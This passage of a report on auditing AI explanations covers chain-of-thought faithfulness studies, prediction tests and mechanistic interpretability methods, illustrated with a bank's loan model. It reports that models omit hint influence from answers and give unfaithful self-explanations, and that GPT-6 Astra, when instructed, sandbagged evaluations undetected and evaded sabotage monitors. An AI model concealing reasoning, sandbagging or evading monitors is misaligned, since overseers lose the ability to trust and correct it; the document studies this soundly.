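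Comparisons between models scored in the same way are safer. When Claude was the judge, the twelve models' scores ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent, and model size explained very little of the variation. A bank that wants to rely on a model's stated reasons would have to test that model, since it could infer little from another model's results.

### What the thinking text contains and the answer leaves out

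Reasoning models write their chain of thought in a separate thinking text before giving an answer, and users may see only the answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) compares the two using nearly the same data. The study searches both texts for words associated with the hint in 10,506 cases where the model followed the hint to a wrong answer.

| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer doesn't mention it |
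|---|---|---|
| Thinking text mentions the hint | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| Thinking text doesn't mention it | 0.5% | 11.8% |

A reader who saw only the answers would have missed the hint in about two-thirds of cases, compared with 11.8 per cent for one who could also read the thinking text. The models differed widely. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, mentioned the hint in 93 per cent of its thinking texts but in none of its 819 answers, whereas Qwen3.5-27B mentioned it in the thinking text but not the answer only 19.6 per cent of the time. The gap between thinking text and answer was widest for the hint about an earlier conversation, at 72.2 per cent, and narrowest for the hint involving the professor, at 38.7 per cent.

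The 55.4 per cent figure probably overstates how much the answers conceal. The search words include "source", "evaluation" and "sequence", which can easily appear in a science question unrelated to the hint. A thinking text thousands of words long is also more likely to contain them than a short answer. The prompts asked the models only to choose an option, so a brief answer need not be an attempt to hide anything. Young suggests the gap is a side effect of training, because developers who reward only the final answer put no direct pressure on the models to carry mentions of the hint over from the thinking text to the answer.

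The reason for the omission makes little difference to an applicant who disputes a refusal. If the bank sends her only the model's answer, she may never see the factor that appeared in the thinking text.

### Incomplete accounts and false ones

Suppose a model picks C after seeing the professor's hint, and explains that C fits the boiling point given in the question. This explanation is false if the boiling point made no difference, and true but incomplete if the model needed both the hint and the boiling point to settle on C. The hint test checks only whether the explanation mentions the hint, so the explanation fails in both cases.

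Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that researchers have often mistaken incomplete explanations for unfaithful ones, since any readable explanation has to leave something out. They first reproduced the usual result on three small models. When a hint made a model switch its answer, the chain of thought didn't mention the hint in at least 80 per cent of cases. They then applied other tests to the chains of thought that had left out the hint.

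In one test, researchers replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots. If the answer changed, the model had been relying on the text. The answer changed in more than 20 per cent of cases in many settings, and in 60 per cent for one combination of model and hint. In another test, researchers adjusted the model's weights to make it unlearn a single reasoning step, then checked whether its answer changed. For one of the small models, at least half of the chains of thought they could test contained a step that changed the answer when unlearned.

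They also measured how much of the hint's influence passed through the text. Let $x$ be the question and $x_h$ the same question with the hint. The model writes the chain of thought $c$ for the first and $c_h$ for the second. If $p$ is the probability of the hinted answer, then, averaged over many questions,

$$\text{direct effect}=p(x_h,c)-p(x,c), \qquad \text{indirect effect}=p(x,c_h)-p(x,c)$$

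The test for the indirect effect gives the model the question without the hint, followed by the reasoning it wrote when the hint was present. Reasoning written with the professor hint raised the probability of the hinted answer for all three small models on every dataset, even though it never mentioned a professor. The reasoning therefore partly influenced the answer and was not just a justification for an answer already settled.

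This is good evidence that chains of thought influence a model's answers, but it is less reassuring for an auditor. In Arcuschin and colleagues' loan pair, the text about the debt-to-income ratio may well have pushed the model towards rejection, in which case it would pass all of these tests. The auditor still would not learn from it that changing the sentence about religion had changed the decision. Whether an explanation is false or just incomplete, it is of little use to her if it leaves out the factor she is looking for.

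Zaman and Srivastava also argue that models would mention more hints if they had more attempts. They drew 128 responses to each question and estimated the chance that at least one of $k$ responses would mention the hint. If $n$ responses switch to the hinted answer and $c$ of them mention the hint (here $c$ is a count), this is

$$1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

For one small model, Gemma 3 4B, the chance of mentioning the hint at least once came close to 90 per cent with 16 attempts. Much of the increase over a single attempt is arithmetic. A model that mentions the hint in 13 per cent of its responses has an 89 per cent chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 independent attempts. However, a bank normally reads one explanation per application.

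The small models' rates of mentioning hints hardly rose with more attempts when the hints were hidden in metadata or in the layout of examples. The researchers conclude that the measure can distinguish incomplete explanations from unfaithful ones. But a mention rate close to zero would produce the same pattern, so I would not put much weight on this.

The language model that identified mentions of the hint was also inaccurate. Only 36 per cent of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31 per cent of the real ones. Zaman and Srivastava therefore repeated the dots and unlearning tests on chains of thought that contained none of the hint's words, and reached the same conclusions.

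*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, argues more broadly that existing faithfulness tests don't suit self-explanations. One reason is that asking a model to explain itself can make its answers less accurate, so it may behave differently in the test than in ordinary use.

### Predicting the next answer

A reader can also judge an explanation by whether it lets her predict what the model will do. *Self-CTRL* (2026) gives the example of a model whose explanation of itself is that it refuses prompts if and only if they contain the word "bomb". This would be a bad policy, but if the explanation is accurate, she can predict which prompts the model will refuse.

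Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models this way on 7,000 pairs of questions. Most of the questions resembled the loan case. They described a person in a few lines and asked whether that person had heart disease, say, or earned more than $50,000. The second question in each pair described someone who differed in at most two respects. Another language model, the predictor, saw the first question and its answer, and predicted the answer to the second, once without the explanation and once with it. If $A$ is the predictor's accuracy, the score is

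$$\text{normalised gain}=\frac{A_{\text{with}}-A_{\text{without}}}{1-A_{\text{without}}}$$

If explanations raise accuracy from 80 to 86 per cent, they remove 6 of the 20 percentage points of error, or 30 per cent of it.

All 18 models had a positive gain, from 11.0 to 36.5 per cent. But depending on the model, about 6 to 15 per cent of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the next answer wrong after reading them. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should stay on course and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It stayed on course, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women were swapped, it swerved into the men. A bank that relied on the average gain could not tell which of its explanations were misleading.

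Any sensible explanation might help a predictor, whoever wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations did better in all five model families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of normalised gain. The researchers take this as evidence that models have some access to their own reasoning that outsiders lack. But the advantage is small, since explanations from other models achieved roughly nine-tenths of the gain.

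Mayne and colleagues prefer prediction to the hint test partly because capable models are becoming harder to sway with hints, which leaves few changed answers to study. That may be true of the leading commercial models, but each of the twelve open models in Young's study still switched to the hinted answer on 20 to 45 per cent of hinted questions.

People seem to benefit less from a model's explanations than language models do. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions. With its explanations, their accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. On the same kind of task, strong language models gained about 15 percentage points in accuracy and weak ones about 30. The volunteers did best when the explanation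 stated a criterion they could apply to the follow-up question. Sometimes a persuasive but irrelevant detail led them to abandon a correct prediction. The study is small and GPT-4 is an old model, but the large rise in confidence and very small rise in accuracy are what we would expect if the explanations were more plausible than faithful.

### Behaviour that nobody planted

Users' prompts are much messier than hints and tables of personal details. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for odd behaviour in responses to real user prompts, then investigated it by editing the prompts. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30, which suggests that the original names had misled the model.

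The researchers used thousands of these experiments to train models to predict whether a given edit would change their own behaviour. The models improved considerably, even on kinds of prompt not seen in training, but they did only about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, an outside model with no such training. Two small models trained on data about each other predicted each other's behaviour as accurately as their own. These results don't support Mayne and colleagues' claim of special self-knowledge. However, Mayne and colleagues compared explanations that the models already gave, and a small advantage in those might not show up in trained yes-or-no predictions.

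Training the models to write open-ended explanations worked less well. On new cases, they helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations made confident, specific claims that were often wrong. Karvonen and colleagues also cite a training method by Hase and Potts that raised scores by 35 percentage points on a hint test but by only 2 on more general questions. Training can evidently improve results on the hint test without making explanations much better elsewhere.

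Karvonen and colleagues ran the same test on internal evidence. They gave a predictor the conversation and a proposed edit, and let it consult one of three tools that read the model's activations, including a sparse autoencoder. None of the tools improved on the predictions it made from the conversation alone. The tools often detected both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely indicated that one caused the other. One tool produces descriptions in words, and these stated the causal link for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that mattered. The experiment excluded activation patching and other interventions, since those would come close to running the edit itself. It is therefore evidence against reading activations as a way to explain everyday behaviour, but provides little evidence about mechanistic explanations that rest on interventions.

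### Carrying the one

An explanation can predict a model's answers perfectly and still misdescribe how the model reaches them. For example, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and found two parallel paths. One estimates that the sum is near 92, and the other uses the 6 and the 9 to work out that the last digit is 5. Together they give 95.

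When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it said that it added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the one, then added the tens, as children learn to do at school. Their tracing showed no such procedure. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition from human-written text, but learned to do addition through a separate process in training that gave it no insight into its own method.

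The school method gives the right answer to every sum, so a reader who believed the model's explanation would correctly predict every answer the model gets right. Only the mistakes could reveal that the model uses a different method. Forgetting to carry makes a sum ten too small, while a poor estimate combined with the right last digit could make it ten too small or ten too large. A developer who relied on the model's account to fix wrong sums would therefore look for the wrong fault.

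The model answered without writing out its steps, so its explanation came entirely afterwards. If it had written the steps out first, it could have used them to reach the answer, as Zaman and Srivastava's models did with their chains of thought. The example is a reason for caution about justifications requested after the fact, but less so about reasoning that a model writes down as it goes.

### Reasoning that is becoming harder to monitor

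Developers also use chains of thought to watch for misbehaviour. A monitor, usually another language model, can detect misbehaviour from an incomplete account if the text contains enough evidence of it. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* quotes OpenAI's definition of *monitorability* as the extent to which a chain of thought contains incriminating information about the model's misbehaviour.

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it reported that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra is better at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past the company's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign that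 Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking text, and believes the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning.

OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade the monitors, and that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. But the system card, as quoted in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, also reports a decrease in monitorability on OpenAI's standard evaluations. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card as saying the decrease was "substantial" and appeared across most output lengths.

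A less revealing chain of thought also weakens other measurements that depend on it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how often Astra reasons about being graded or monitored, and a 9 September revision emphasises that this counts only reasoning that appears in the chain of thought. A model that wrote less about being graded would score lower, even if grading influenced it just as much. OpenAI still monitors Astra's chains of thought, but concludes from the results that it is important to develop auditing methods that go beyond reading a model's chain of thought.

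Some of OpenAI's own researchers had anticipated the problem. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* notes that several of them, including Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote a 2025 paper that called chain-of-thought monitoring valuable but "fragile". Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes a further concern, that Astra's looped transformer passes activations through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation without writing anything down. The safety experts Fortune quotes worried less about the effect on Astra than about other companies taking the design further, until people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all. One of them, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

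## Checking a mechanistic explanation

Although a mechanistic explanation doesn't rely on what a model writes about itself, it depends on investigators' choices about which components to study, how to intervene on them and how to score the result. Bad choices can lead investigators to a convincing mechanism that the model never uses. Careful investigators therefore first state a falsifiable hypothesis, then locate components that might implement the proposed mechanism, intervene on them, repeat the intervention on random components, and finally predict the model's behaviour on inputs they haven't yet examined.

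### From hypothesis to patching

A good hypothesis about a mechanism names specific parts of the model, so that an experiment could show it to be false. "The loan model uses religion" is too vague, because almost any result would fit it. A transformer contains *attention heads*, which copy information from one position in the text to another, and *MLP blocks*, which process the information at each position. A more specific hypothesis is that three particular attention heads carry the applicant's religious affiliation to the end of the application, where it raises the score for "approve". This would be false if changing those heads did not affect the decision, or if changing any other three heads affected it just as much.

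In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) divide mechanistic methods into those that only observe a network and those that change it. Observation can identify candidate components with little computation, but it cannot confirm them. Intervening on each connection requires a separate run of the model, so researchers often estimate the effects instead. Barez and colleagues describe edge attribution patching, which needs only two runs and one gradient calculation. It multiplies the change in each activation by the output's sensitivity to that activation. This assumes that the effect grows in proportion to the change, so the method can miss a component that matters only past some threshold.

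The next step is to patch the candidates. Suppose that the model's score for "approve" exceeds its score for "reject" by 4.0 on the original application, and that this margin falls to 0 when the investigator alters the sentence about religion. She runs the altered application again, but overwrites the activations of the three heads with those from the original run. The margin rises to 3.0, so the patch has restored

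$$\frac{3.0-0}{4.0-0}=75\%$$

of the difference. Barez and colleagues note that this fraction becomes unstable when the two runs have nearly the same margin, and that it can exceed 100 per cent or fall below zero.

The shares need not add up to 100 per cent, so we cannot infer that the other components are responsible for the remaining 25 per cent. If two heads, A and B, both carry the affiliation, the result for A alone depends on how the network combines them.

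| | Margin restored by patching A into the altered run | Margin lost by removing A from the original run |
|---|---|---|
| Either head is enough | 100% | 0% |
| The network needs both | 0% | 100% |

An investigator needs to test both removing and restoring activations, because removal alone would miss A in the first network and restoration alone would miss it in the second. A set of components is *necessary* if removing it damages the behaviour, and *sufficient* if it reproduces the behaviour when all other components keep their values from the altered run.

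Even a large effect may not be specific to the chosen heads. Patching the whole network would restore 100 per cent, and patching a large enough random part of it might restore a good deal. Barez and colleagues recommend comparing the result with random sets of the same size. Restoring 75 per cent is impressive if random trios of heads restore 5 per cent on average, but it barely supports the hypothesis if they restore 70 per cent.

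The investigator used a particular set of applications to find her three heads, so the last test needs others with different wording, religions and kinds of loan. She should also check that patching the heads doesn't disturb unrelated behaviour. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* uses the term *interpretability illusion* for a plausible explanation that fails on broader data.

### Scoring a whole circuit

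To test a circuit, researchers *ablate* everything outside it, which means overwriting those activations so that they no longer carry information about the input in question. They then measure how much of the behaviour survives:

$$f(C)=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ measures the behaviour, for example as the margin between "approve" and "reject". $m(C)$ is its value with the circuit alone, $m(\varnothing)$ with everything ablated, and $m(M)$ with the full model. If these values are 3.1, 0.4 and 4.0, the score is $(3.1 - 0.4)/(4.0 - 0.4) = 2.7/3.6$, or 75 per cent.

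The same three heads can get a different result under ablation than under patching. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, point out that when researchers patch a circuit into an altered run, the restored signal can still reach the output through components outside the circuit. Ablating everything outside the circuit blocks those routes, so it is the stricter test of whether the circuit includes enough components.

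The full network always scores 100 per cent, so a high score means little unless the circuit is small. A circuit is *minimal* if removing any one component makes it match the model less well. In symbols, if $F$ measures the mismatch between circuit and model, then for every component $k$ in the circuit

$$F(M,\,C\setminus\{k\})>F(M,\,C)$$

A circuit is *complete* if it accounts for all of the behaviour, including any backup routes. The two requirements can conflict. When either head is enough, A alone scores 100 per cent and is minimal but incomplete, and adding B makes the circuit complete but no longer minimal. If a developer trusted the minimal circuit and deleted A to stop the model using religion, the decisions would not change. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in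 a behaviour.

### How well the methods find circuits

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for comparing methods of finding circuits. It uses four language models, the largest with 8 billion weights, and tasks such as arithmetic, multiple-choice questions and completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with the right name. Any cut-off for a circuit's size is arbitrary, so each method produces circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the network's connections to all of them. One measure is the average gap between the circuits' scores and 1 across this range, so 0 is best.

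Random circuits had an average gap of about 0.75, which is the value they would have if they recovered nothing at any size up to half the network. A refined version of edge attribution patching had gaps between 0.00 and 0.22, depending on the model and task, so the search methods are finding something that random selection doesn't.

The average gap can be low even if no one has found a circuit small enough for a person to follow. The average covers all circuit sizes, and circuits with up to 5 per cent of the connections make up only a twentieth of the range. If all of those circuits failed completely while those with 10 per cent or more were perfect, the average gap would still be only about 0.07. In a model with billions of weights, a tenth of the connections is far too many for a person to follow.

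Mueller and colleagues also trained a small model to implement a known circuit, so they could measure how likely each method was to rank a connection inside that circuit above one outside it. The best method scored 0.81 and random ranking scored 0.44. Patching every connection exactly, one at a time, scored only 0.28. They suggest that they ran this slow method on too few examples, and that testing connections separately may not predict the effect of changing several together.

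Three teams entered eight methods in a later competition on the same benchmark. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* that combining several methods' scores helped, as did discarding connections whose effect changed sign between samples of the data. These techniques improved the average gap only slightly. The best entries reached 0.02 for the sentence about Mary and John in GPT-2 Small, only matching what Mueller and colleagues had already achieved by patching every connection exactly. On multiple-choice questions in the largest model, the method that discards unstable connections had a gap of 0.45, against 0.09 for a simpler method.

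The teams did better on a second measure, which gives higher scores to circuits that help the model get the right answer. Circuits from one combined method averaged 243 per cent of GPT-2 Small's own score. A circuit that outperforms its model has left out components that lower the model's score. A high value can therefore help researchers find what drives a behaviour, but it is a poor sign that the circuit describes the model faithfully.

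### Matching an algorithm to the network

A list of components shows where a behaviour happens, but not what the components compute. To find out what they compute, researchers propose a simple algorithm and check whether the network behaves as if it were running that algorithm. *Causal abstraction* is the claim that each step of the algorithm corresponds to particular activations, and that changing a step affects the answer in the same way as changing the matching activations.

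Mueller and colleagues tested the idea that language models add two-digit numbers by carrying the one. This algorithm carries a 1 for 17 + 25, giving 42, and carries nothing for 30 + 47. If we run it on 17 + 25 but use the carried digit from 30 + 47, the answer becomes 32. The researchers make the same swap in the network by copying the activations that supposedly hold the carried digit from the 30 + 47 run into the 17 + 25 run. If the network also answers 32, the result supports the hypothesis. The share of such swaps on which the algorithm and the network agree is the *interchange intervention accuracy*.

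For carrying, the best agreement was 65 per cent in Llama 3.1 and 44 per cent in Gemma 2. On multiple-choice science questions, the best methods found activations that behaved like the chosen answer in 99 to 100 per cent of swaps. Carrying is a poor description of how these models add, at least in the places the researchers looked. This fits what Lindsey and colleagues found when they traced addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku. It is encouraging that the test can reject an algorithm even if it gives the right answer to every sum.

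The benchmark also compared ways of dividing up the activations. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than the raw activations. For the chosen answer in Gemma 2, the best agreement was 89 per cent with the features and 99 per cent without them.

For this part of the benchmark, the researchers excluded every example the model got wrong. That makes the test cleaner, but an explanation of how a model gets sums right may not help a developer who is trying to fix the ones it gets wrong.

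### What a substitute leaves out

When a sparse autoencoder rewrites activations as features, the result never matches the original exactly, so any explanation in terms of those features describes a slightly different network. Barez and colleagues measure how much this matters by putting the rewritten activations back into the model and recording its loss, which is its average prediction error:

$$\text{loss recovery}=\frac{L_{\text{rewritten}}-L_{\text{ablated}}}{L_{\text{original}}-L_{\text{ablated}}}$$

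If a model's loss is 2.0 originally, 10.0 with the activations ablated and 2.4 with rewritten activations, then loss recovery is 95 per cent, even though rewriting the activations has raised the loss by a fifth. The percentage is high because ablation does so much damage that almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison.

The average also doesn't show what information the features leave out. If the leftover part carries the applicant's religion, the model will seem from its features to ignore religion, even if religion affects its decision. An investigator can test for this by swapping only the leftover part between two runs. If the decision changes, the features have missed part of the cause.

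The labels on the features can be wrong too. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* warns of *absorption*, in which a feature that seems to represent a concept does not activate in some cases where the concept is present. For instance, a "religion" feature might not activate on an application that mentions Quakers because a more specific feature activates instead. An auditor who searched only for the "religion" feature would wrongly clear the application.

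An *attribution graph* shows how features influence one another on a single prompt. Barez and colleagues describe Circuit Tracer, a tool for building these graphs that Ameisen and colleagues introduced in 2025. It replaces the model's MLP blocks with a second network whose features people can label, keeps the original attention heads, and calculates how strongly each active feature feeds into later ones. The replacement only approximates the MLP blocks, so the graph may miss part of the real mechanism. Graphs also have too many features and links to read until someone prunes or groups them.

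The graph can also omit influences that act through attention, because the tool holds each attention head's pattern on that prompt fixed to calculate direct influences between features. Suppose that an applicant's religion doesn't feed into the decision directly, but makes the model attend more to her debts. The graph would show a strong link from debt to rejection and no link from religion, even though changing the religion would change the decision. The graph is built from the model's internals, but it would have the same omission as the chain of thought from Arcuschin and colleagues' loan pair.

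A graph or a set of features is best treated as a hypothesis about the original model. To confirm it, the investigator has to intervene on that model and see whether the predicted change occurs.

### Several mechanisms for one behaviour

Even if a circuit passes every test, a completely different circuit might pass them too. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studied networks small enough to check nearly every possibility. One of them has two hidden layers of three neurons and computes XOR, a logical function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

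The researchers ran every possible circuit as a separate network, and 85 of them computed XOR perfectly. For each one, they looked for ways to read its neurons as logic gates such as AND and OR that were consistent with the activations. They found an average of about 536 readings per circuit, or 45,543 in all. They also took two different algorithms for XOR and searched for places in the network that matched the steps of each. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in a total of 159 different ways.

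Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if the available data could determine its value. By that standard, this tiny network's mechanism is not identifiable under the field's usual tests. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. The problem shrank when they trained a network on several functions at once, which gives some hope for language models, since these are trained on a huge variety of tasks. But the improvement stopped at about four functions. They acknowledge that large models may behave differently, but argue that someone would have to show why.

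Preferring the smallest circuit may not single out one explanation, because two equally small circuits can both reproduce the model's output perfectly. Richer interventions can help. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) works through a network like the one in which either head is enough. Ablation alone cannot distinguish between the circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B}, since all three reproduce the output. But if the investigator forces A to signal a minority religion when the application mentions none, the model responds, whereas {B} predicts no response and is ruled out. Forcing B in the same way rules out {A}, leaving only {A, B}. In a large network, however, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish between the candidates.

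How much non-identifiability matters depends on the task. A developer who wants to change how the model treats one kind of application can use any circuit that correctly predicts the effect of her edit. But if an auditor wants to certify that religion has *no* influence, finding one circuit that reproduces the decisions without using religion proves little, because another circuit in the same network may use it. Seth and Sankarapu want internal evidence for claims of absence like this one, which non-identifiability undermines most.

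### Effects that patching creates

An intervention can also activate a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. This risk is greatest when researchers patch a direction that mixes several activations.

Suppose a layer contains two activations, $h_1$ and $h_2$. The first is 1 if the application mentions a minority religion and 0 otherwise, but no later layer uses it. Later layers add $4h_2$ to the margin, but $h_2$ is 0 on every real application. The original run has $(h_1,h_2)=(1,0)$ and the altered run has $(0,0)$. The margin differs by 4.0 between the runs, and this difference comes from elsewhere in the network.

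An investigator now patches the direction that mixes the two activations equally. Copying only that part of the original run into the altered one gives $(0.5,0.5)$, which adds 2.0 to the margin. She concludes that she has found half of the mechanism, but she is wrong, because $h_1$ has no effect on anything and $h_2$ never varies. Copying both activations in full would have restored nothing, since $h_2$ is 0 in both runs. When a partial patch restores more than the full one, it has probably pushed the network into a state that real inputs don't produce.

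Méloux and colleagues recount a dispute about such *dormant pathways*. Makelov and colleagues argued in 2023 that they can lead researchers to misrepresent the mechanism. Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that the explanations they found by this kind of method still let people predict and manipulate the model. Both can be right, because the importance of dormancy depends on the purpose of the explanation. A developer who wants to change the model's behaviour may not care whether the model used the pathway before. Someone investigating an incident does care, because a pathway that was dormant at the time did not cause the harm.

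### How the ablation changes the score

The most studied circuit in a language model completes sentences like the one about Mary and John. Wang and colleagues described it in 2023 and reported that it recovered 87 per cent of GPT-2 Small's margin between the right and wrong names. They ablated whole components, replacing their activations with an average over other sentences. Miller and colleagues measured the circuit again while varying details of the method. When they ablated individual connections instead, which fits the original hypothesis better, the median score was well over 100 per cent. Other reasonable choices gave scores below zero.

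The score also depends on whether it is calculated from total margins or averaged across sentences. Suppose the full model has margins of 4.0 and 0.5 on two sentences, and the circuit has 3.0 and 1.0. The circuit's total is 4.0 out of 4.5, or 89 per cent. Its scores on the two sentences are 75 and 200 per cent, which average 138 per cent. Wang and colleagues used the first calculation, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher figures with the second. They also found that scores on single sentences varied enormously, and a few were in the tens of thousands of per cent. A circuit that matches the model well on average can therefore match it badly on the case somebody wants explained.

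Some of this variation arises because investigators are asking different questions. If the investigator replaces activations in the loan model with zeros, she removes everything they carry, including the fact that the text is a loan application, so the circuit must include whatever recognises loan applications. If she replaces them with activations from the twin application, she removes only what differs between the two, and the circuit can be much smaller.

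Miller and colleagues confirmed this on tiny transformers compiled from written programs, so the correct circuits were known. Earlier researchers had found that three search methods failed to recover those circuits in full. However, they had defined the correct circuits using ablation with zeros, while the methods swapped in activations from other inputs. When Miller and colleagues used the same type of ablation for both, all three methods recovered the circuits perfectly. A circuit score of 87 per cent can therefore be interpreted only if the report also states what replaced the ablated activations and how the scores were averaged.

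### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it ran many comparisons without correcting for chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that research on neural networks has the same problem. It cites studies in which sparse autoencoders, circuit searches and causal abstraction methods produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

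The remedy it proposes extends the randomisation test that Adebayo and colleagues used for saliency maps. Apply the method to the trained network and record how well the explanation fits. Then give the network random weights, apply the method again, and repeat $B$ times. The probability of doing this well by chance is about

$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of random networks that score at least as high}}{B+1}$$

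If 4 of 100 random networks match the trained one, $p$ is 5/101, or just under 0.05. If none match, 20 random networks are enough to bring $p$ below 0.05.

The paper applied the test to BERT, an older language model, using probes that predict whether a film review is positive. The probes comfortably beat guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on random networks at any layer. For parts of speech, only the middle layers passed. The other layers may still contain the information, because much of it is already in the words and random layers preserve it. Similarly, a probe could probably find an applicant's religion in a loan model with random weights, because the application states it.

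In a third experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from a small model's activations. The representations of the place names already contained much of this information before the first layer. By the last layers, probes did clearly better on the trained network than on random ones, so the trained network had added some information.

This test rules out explanations that reflect only the input or the method. It can't distinguish between two circuits that both beat the random networks, and the paper calls it a low bar. The test applies to usefulness as well as faithfulness, because, as the paper points out, a study of how useful an explanation is can mislead in the same way unless it compares the explanation with a meaningless one.

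### Descriptions of activations in words

Some newer tools describe activations in plain language. An *activation oracle* is a language model that takes another network's activations as input and answers questions about them. A *natural language autoencoder* has two parts, one that describes an activation in words and another that is trained to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Their output is far easier to read than a circuit, but because these tools are language models, they can invent plausible details. Given activations from a model processing a loan application, such a tool might report that the model is "weighing the applicant's unstable employment" only because loan applications often raise that issue.

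An investigator can catch some of the details the tool makes up by giving it activations from a different application, or random activations. If its description still mentions unstable employment, that detail comes from the tool. She can also edit the application so that the job is clearly secure and see whether the description changes.

With a natural language autoencoder, she can also test a claim by deleting it from the description and rebuilding the activation. Suppose deleting the sentence about religion raises the rebuilding error from 20 to 45 per cent, while deleting the one about employment raises it to only 21 per cent. Then the employment sentence was contributing almost nothing to the rebuilding, and may well be invented.

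A large increase is weaker evidence that a claim is true, because the two parts learn together and could develop a private code in which "unstable employment" stands for something unrelated. Rewording the description while keeping its meaning can test for this. If the second part can no longer rebuild the activation, the information was in the choice of words rather than in what they mean to a reader.

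Even an accurate description of an activation, like a probe, shows only that the information is present. To find out whether the model uses it, the investigator still has to change the activation and check whether the decision changes. Experiments have also tested directly whether these tools help auditors find hidden behaviour, which is a separate question.

### Proposed standards

Barez and colleagues propose that researchers judge every mechanistic explanation on five dimensions.

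| Dimension | What it asks | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do the scores for components match the effects of changing them? | Correlation between scores and measured effects |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the components account for? | Share of inputs on which changing them has a meaningful effect |
| Stability | Does the finding survive a new random seed, setting or paraphrase? | Overlap between the features found with different seeds |
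| Causal validity | Are the components necessary, sufficient and specific to this behaviour? | Effects of removing them, isolating them and testing other behaviours |
| Human interpretability | Can people understand the explanation and use it? | Change in the share of errors that people fix |

They want researchers to report all five, along with failures and comparisons with simpler methods, because many papers show only favourable examples. They also concede that running the full set of tests takes substantial resources, that thresholds such as "meaningful effect" are somewhat arbitrary, and that human studies are slow and their results may depend on who takes part. For example, a loan officer may have no use for a circuit diagram that a specialist finds clear.

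The last dimension includes the measure closest to a developer's needs:

$$\text{debugging utility}=P(\text{error fixed}\mid\text{explanation})-P(\text{error fixed}\mid\text{no explanation})$$

If people do better with a mechanistic explanation than with none, that result would justify giving them the explanation. It would not show that the explanation is better than a behavioural one, which usually takes less work to produce. To test that, the comparison group needs the behavioural explanation and the same amount of time.

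Even with a set of measures, someone still has to check that researchers applied them properly. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, a proposal from June 2026, describes two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism. A third study later showed that both were partly right, but that their methods had made the results impossible to compare. Until then, anyone relying on either paper would have had no warning of the problem.

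The proposal would add continuous review alongside ordinary peer review. Researchers would post replications, failed experiments and criticisms on a shared platform at any time, because these now tend to get lost in chat servers and private messages. The community would turn recurring lessons into guidelines for auditors, such as running every method on a random network. The proposal compares these guidelines with the reporting rules for gene-expression experiments in biology. It warns against treating them as a checklist that certifies a study as correct, and against trusting the review system before people have tested it in practice.

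Its third part is a record of what each claim depends on. If a bank's safety case relied on a "religion" feature and another team later found that the feature misses some applicants, the record would show which conclusions needed rechecking. According to the proposal, the platform would be of little use unless researchers volunteered to check one another's work.

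## Finding and repairing a fault

Suppose the bank's loan model refuses applicants whose finances look sound. The developer has to find the cause, remove it and check that the removal worked. If the cause is a spurious cue, such as one branch's form layout, her usual tests may not reveal it, because test applications from the same branches contain the same cue and the model will do as well on them as it did in training.

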